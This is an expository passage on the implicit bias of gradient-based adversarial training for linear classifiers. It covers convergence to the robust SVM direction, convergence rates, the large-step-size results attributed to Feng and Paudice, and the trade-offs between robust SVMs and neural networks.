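If the model is linear, adversarial training by gradient descent tends towards a robust SVM, even though its loss function contains no margin. Once a linear classifier separates the classes, doubling all its weights lowers the logistic loss further. The weights therefore grow without limit, and only their direction converges. Many directions separate the data, and the one that an algorithm favours without explicit instruction is called its implicit bias.

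For ordinary gradient descent, this direction is that of the standard SVM without an offset. Li, Fang and colleagues proved in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) that adversarial training with a small enough Euclidean bound leads to the same direction. This agrees with the earlier finding that robust training does not help in the Euclidean norm when the classes are far enough apart.

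Adversarial training does reach this direction faster. After T steps, the error in the direction shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T, compared with 1/ln T for ordinary training. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the two rates give 0.001 and 0.07 after a million steps. To get the faster rate, the defender has to choose the bound according to the number of steps. Charles, Rajput and colleagues (2019) similarly concluded in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* that ordinary gradient descent may need exponentially many steps to achieve a large margin, while gradient-based adversarial training needs only polynomially many.

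The bound c must be small enough for a linear classifier to separate the data even after the worst changes. If it is larger, Li and colleagues show that the weights stop growing and that adversarial training equals ordinary training with an explicit penalty on the dual norm. With the exponential loss they use, this is easy to see. Each example's worst-case loss is

exp(−y w·x + c‖w‖\*) = exp(c‖w‖\*) × exp(−y w·x)

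The first factor is the same for every example. Taking the logarithm of the total loss therefore turns it into a separate term, c‖w‖\*.

### The theorem for large steps

For an attacker who can change every feature by up to c, the preferred direction is no longer that of the standard SVM. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, study logistic regression without an offset and with the worst-case loss from Goodfellow and colleagues' example. They assume that some linear classifier separates the data after every permitted change. The robust max-margin direction is the w of length 1 that maximises

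the minimum over i of yᵢ w·xᵢ − c‖w‖₁

Rescaling w so that this minimum equals 1 turns the problem into finding the shortest w that satisfies yᵢ w·xᵢ − c‖w‖₁ ≥ 1 for every example. This is the robust SVM with a large C and no offset.

Their theorem states that gradient descent converges to this direction for any constant step size η > 0. After t steps, the error in the direction is at most of the order of

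ln ln t / ln t

The proof splits the weights into a part along the robust direction and a part at right angles to it. The first grows at least like ln t and the second at most like ln ln t, so the first eventually dominates. An earlier result by Li and colleagues required steps that shrink exponentially with the square root of the number of features. For 784 pixels, that means a factor of about e⁻²⁸, less than one in a trillion, which is too small to be practical.

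The two training points from the earlier sections, a malicious one at (2, 1) and a benign one at (−2, −1), illustrate the theorem. Ordinary training tends towards the direction (2, 1). With c = 1, adversarial training tends towards (1, 0), which drops the weaker feature, as the robust SVM does.

But convergence can be very slow. Feng and Paudice give two training points, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both in class +1, for which the rate is exact when c = 1/4. At that rate, the error in the direction is still about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion. A quadratic program finds the same direction, (1, 0), without taking these steps.

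Adversarial training can also make the loss harder to reduce. In ordinary training on separable data, the loss eventually falls at every step, and a large step size suited to the number of steps T can reduce it to about 1/T². Feng and Paudice prove that adversarial training has no such general guarantee. For any c between 0 and 2 and any T above 64/c, they construct a data set on which the loss after T steps stays above a positive constant that depends only on c, whatever constant step size is used. If training continues, the loss also rises at infinitely many later steps.

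The data set contains a single example. Its first feature is 2, and each of the other 16T⁴ features is 1/(4T²). The attacker can reverse the sign of every small feature, so a robust classifier should ignore them. The robust SVM gives them zero weight and gives the first feature a weight of 1/(2 − c). Gradient descent instead keeps overshooting zero on the small features' weights, and the many small penalties add up. With T = 100, the example has 1.6 billion features, so the result shows a limit on what theory can guarantee, not what to expect on real data. On any fixed data set that meets the assumption, the loss approaches zero at a rate of about 1/t.

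The choice of training algorithm can provide some robustness even without training on altered inputs. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) shows that steepest descent on a linear model finds the classifier that is most robust in a matching norm. For example, an algorithm that uses only the signs of the gradient, and so changes all weights by the same amount at each step, favours classifiers whose largest weight is small. Like Sec-SVM's cap on the weights, this protects against attackers with a sum-norm limit. *Faster Margin Maximization Rates for Generic and Adversarially Robust Optimization Methods* (2023) extends this analysis to other algorithms and proves faster rates of margin maximization for some of them.

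These theorems do not show that adversarial training turns a deep network into an SVM. Feng and Paudice trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10, but they measured the curvature of the loss, not the direction of the weights. The curvature rose at first in both kinds of training, then usually hovered near 2/η in ordinary training and tended to fall in adversarial training. This is another sign that the two kinds of training behave differently, but it does not identify the classifier that an adversarially trained network approaches.

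### Convexity or learned features?

A robust linear SVM has practical advantages over an adversarially trained network because its training is convex and certifying its robustness takes almost no extra computation. For a task with good features and an attacker whose possible changes are well understood, the SVM is a sensible first choice, and a network would have to detect noticeably more to justify the extra work.

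On images, the linear model's simplicity is its main weakness. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a linear score cannot stay constant near each training example and also differ between examples. A network with enough units can do both, and so can a Gaussian kernel. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that using networks built from radial basis functions can make a model much less vulnerable. But a standard Gaussian kernel compares images pixel by pixel, so it treats a digit and the same digit shifted sideways as quite different inputs. A network can learn features that change little under the shift.

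One can combine an SVM with a neural network by training the SVM on the features that the network computes. The SVM's certificate then applies to changes in those features, whereas an attacker changes the image. If the network never increases Euclidean distances, a certified distance of 0.3 in feature space is also a certified distance of 0.3 for the image. If the network can stretch distances by up to a factor of 100, the certified distance for the image is only 0.003.
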